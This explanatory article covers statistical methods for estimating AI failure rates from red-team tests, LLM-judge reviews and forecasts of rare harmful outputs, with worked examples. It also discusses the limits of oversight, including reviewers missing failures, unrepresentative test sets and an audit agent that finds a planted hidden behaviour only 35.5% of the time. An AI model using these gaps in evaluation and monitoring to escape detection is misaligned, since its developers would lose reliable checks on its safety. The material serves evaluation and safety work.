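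A detection rate can also change when the model does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way with each. For example, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task caught a smaller share of errors after the model was trained with RLHF, so a developer who kept using the old rate would have underestimated how many errors the new version made.

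### What a clean sample can show

If reviewers find no failures in a sample, the developer can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Let *r* be the true rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases contain no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance would be only 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

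*r* = 3 / *n*.

This is the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

The rule assumes that reviewers would recognise any failure in the sample. If they detect only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3 / (*dn*). For 300 cases and a detection rate of 44%, it is 3 / (0.44 × 300), or about 2.3%. Someone also has to check the flags, because reviewers with a 10% false alarm rate would flag about 30 of the 300 cases even if none were failures.

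*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test sets that developers use to support safety claims. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that failed on one request in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean result. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

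The cases also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because their writers make several variants of the same idea. A common correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of variants per idea and ρ measures how similar their results are. With ten variants of each idea and a ρ of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%, or to 4.3% if reviewers also miss 56% of the failures.

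Counting failures by prompt can hide how often a model's answers fail. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 prompts, and the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. In one of the four cases, about half of the model's answers failed. The card did not give the number of harmful answers, so readers could estimate the share of prompts that sometimes fail but not the share of answers that do, which matters more to users.

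The most common problem in practice is that the sample doesn't represent the use the developer cares about. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with. Finding no failures on such a set puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts of that kind, but not for ordinary conversations.

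### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

When two reviewers independently check the same material, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If the second reviewer finds 30% of all errors, then those 30 errors are 30% of 100. In general, the estimated total is

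*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two reviewers' counts and *m* is the overlap. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain unfound.

Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, since a few more or fewer shared errors would change it noticeably. With 12 shared errors, a rough 95% interval for the total is about 65 to 130.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same difficult ones, so the formula gives an underestimate. In the following invented example, the true number of errors is 160.

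| | Easy errors | Difficult errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| First reviewer finds | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Second reviewer finds | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 11.9 | 0.1 | 12 |

The developer sees the same three numbers as before (40, 30 and 12) and again estimates 100 errors, which would leave 42 unfound. In fact, 102 remain unfound.

Capture-recapture estimates the number of errors that the two reviewers could have recognised but happened to miss, so errors that neither could recognise do not affect the estimate. If the texts also contained 1,000 cultural errors that only a reader from Skardu would notice, two reviewers from Karachi would still produce the numbers 40, 30 and 12.

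The two searches also have to be separate. The native speakers in *JuICE* checked each other's findings, so their agreement can't be used as the overlap in the formula. If reviewers instead divide the work, with one looking for factual errors and the other for awkward language, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

Researchers began using capture-recapture in software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) found that the method underestimated the remaining faults because software did not fully meet its assumptions. The paper proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

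Studies disagree about whether two inspectors are enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic after simulating inspections under 48 sets of conditions. However, they mainly asked whether the estimate helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again. An estimate can be far off and still lead to the right decision. For instance, if a team reinspects when 20 or more errors remain, it will correctly reinspect even if the estimate is 42 and the true number is 102.

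El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by Chapman that reduces the bias in small samples. In the first example, it gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97 errors. It allows for differences in reviewers' ability, but not in how difficult errors are to find. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed favoured a model that allows for differences in difficulty. Even that model cannot account for errors that no reviewer can see.

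### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates how often users will encounter a new defect. A count of undiscovered defects would give one that affects one user in a million the same weight as one that affects everyone. The estimate is *s* / *n*, where *s* is the number of defects that came up only once and *n* is the number of times that users encountered a defect. Many defects seen only once suggest that users have yet to encounter others.

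A developer could apply the formula to types of failure. Suppose experts find 200 failures in a random sample of conversations and sort them into types. If ten types occur only once, roughly 10 / 200, or 5%, of future failures will be of a type the experts have not seen.

This estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it matched or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. They tested the formula only on simulated data. The formula also depends on people recognising failures, so user reports would be a poor source of data on errors that an AI states confidently and users accept.

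### Forecasting rare behaviour at a larger scale

Some failures are so rare that a test of any practical size will probably miss them, but a product with millions of users will produce many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere propose a way to forecast such failures from a smaller test. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts. This chance is called the prompt's elicitation probability, and it is informative even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

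The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest prompts,

−ln(−ln *p*) = *A* + *B* ln *n*.

Researchers measure *p* for every prompt in the test, fit a straight line to the ten highest values, and extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

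Suppose that a line fitted to a test of 1,000 prompts gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −ln *p* falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
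|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The method can also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if the risk from each prompt is very low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

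To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer, then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

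The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. But many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores.

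These results depend on the straight line continuing beyond the test, and on the test including the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. Real use may not meet these conditions. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts after release.

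A later test by other researchers was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one case, which the researchers chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts.

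The results probably differ because of the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance with one instruction, so the prompts were fairly similar. People ask chatbots for many different things, and a rare kind of request can be much riskier than anything in the test. The WildChat result covers only one narrow behaviour in fairly small open models, but it is a good reason not to treat such a forecast as an upper bound.

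Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model until its riskiest prompts follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and by a factor of about 60 in an artificial game about revealing a password. They had designed the game so that the original forecast would usually fail.

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million directly takes millions of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering. An answer that is 100,000 times as likely under steering counts as 1/100,000 of an answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts another technique, taken from physics, for the same purpose and suggests using its estimates as inputs to the Anthropic forecast.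 Neither technique helps with prompts that nobody thought to include.

### Dividing a review budget

All the calculations of a failure rate need cases that the developer chose at random, or at least with known probabilities. When people search for failures, as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did, the share of cases that fail depends on how well those people search.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain failure, reviewers have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reviewers who start from a suspicion, a complaint or an unusual score may find it in an afternoon.

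One budget can sometimes serve both aims. Suppose an LLM judge flags 10% of a large conversation log. Half of the flagged conversations and 2% of the others contain a failure, so the true failure rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. The developer doesn't know these failure rates but can pay experts to judge 400 conversations. The table assumes that the experts make no mistakes and choose conversations at random within each group.

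| Conversations judged | Failures found | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from the whole log | 27 | ±2.5 points |
| 113 flagged, 287 not flagged | 62 | ±1.7 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 not flagged | 104 | ±1.9 points |
| 400 flagged | 200 | No estimate possible |

An equal split finds almost four times as many failures as a sample of the whole log and also gives a more precise rate. To calculate the rate, the developer has to weight each group by its share of the log. Dividing 104 by 400 would give 26%, which is too high. Taking all 400 from the flagged group finds the most failures but gives no information about the 90% of conversations that the judge passed.

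When a developer needs to show that failures are rare, the rule of three gives the minimum number of random cases to review. If reviewers detect 44% of failures, an upper bound of 1% requires 3 / (0.44 × 0.01), or about 680 cases, with no failures found. A team that can review 1,000 cases then has about 320 left for targeted searches. A bound of 0.1% would require about 6,800 random cases, which is more than this team can review, so it would do better to report the 1% bound and put more effort into targeted searches.

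A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a random sample that contains no failures. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one search, not a hundred independent tests. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such a search succeeds when there is something to find. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only hold conversations found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. If the chance of a hidden behaviour was 50% beforehand, one such unsuccessful search lowers it to 39% (0.645 / 1.645), assuming the agent never reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

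A successful search can be misleading too. Jones and colleagues warn that a program that optimises prompts to provoke a behaviour may find a prompt that no user would write. It may also miss a common failure by searching in the wrong place. When a search finds a new kind of failure, the developer should look for it in the random sample. The number of cases there gives an estimate of how common the failure is, and the share of those cases that reviewers had already flagged gives their detection rate for it.
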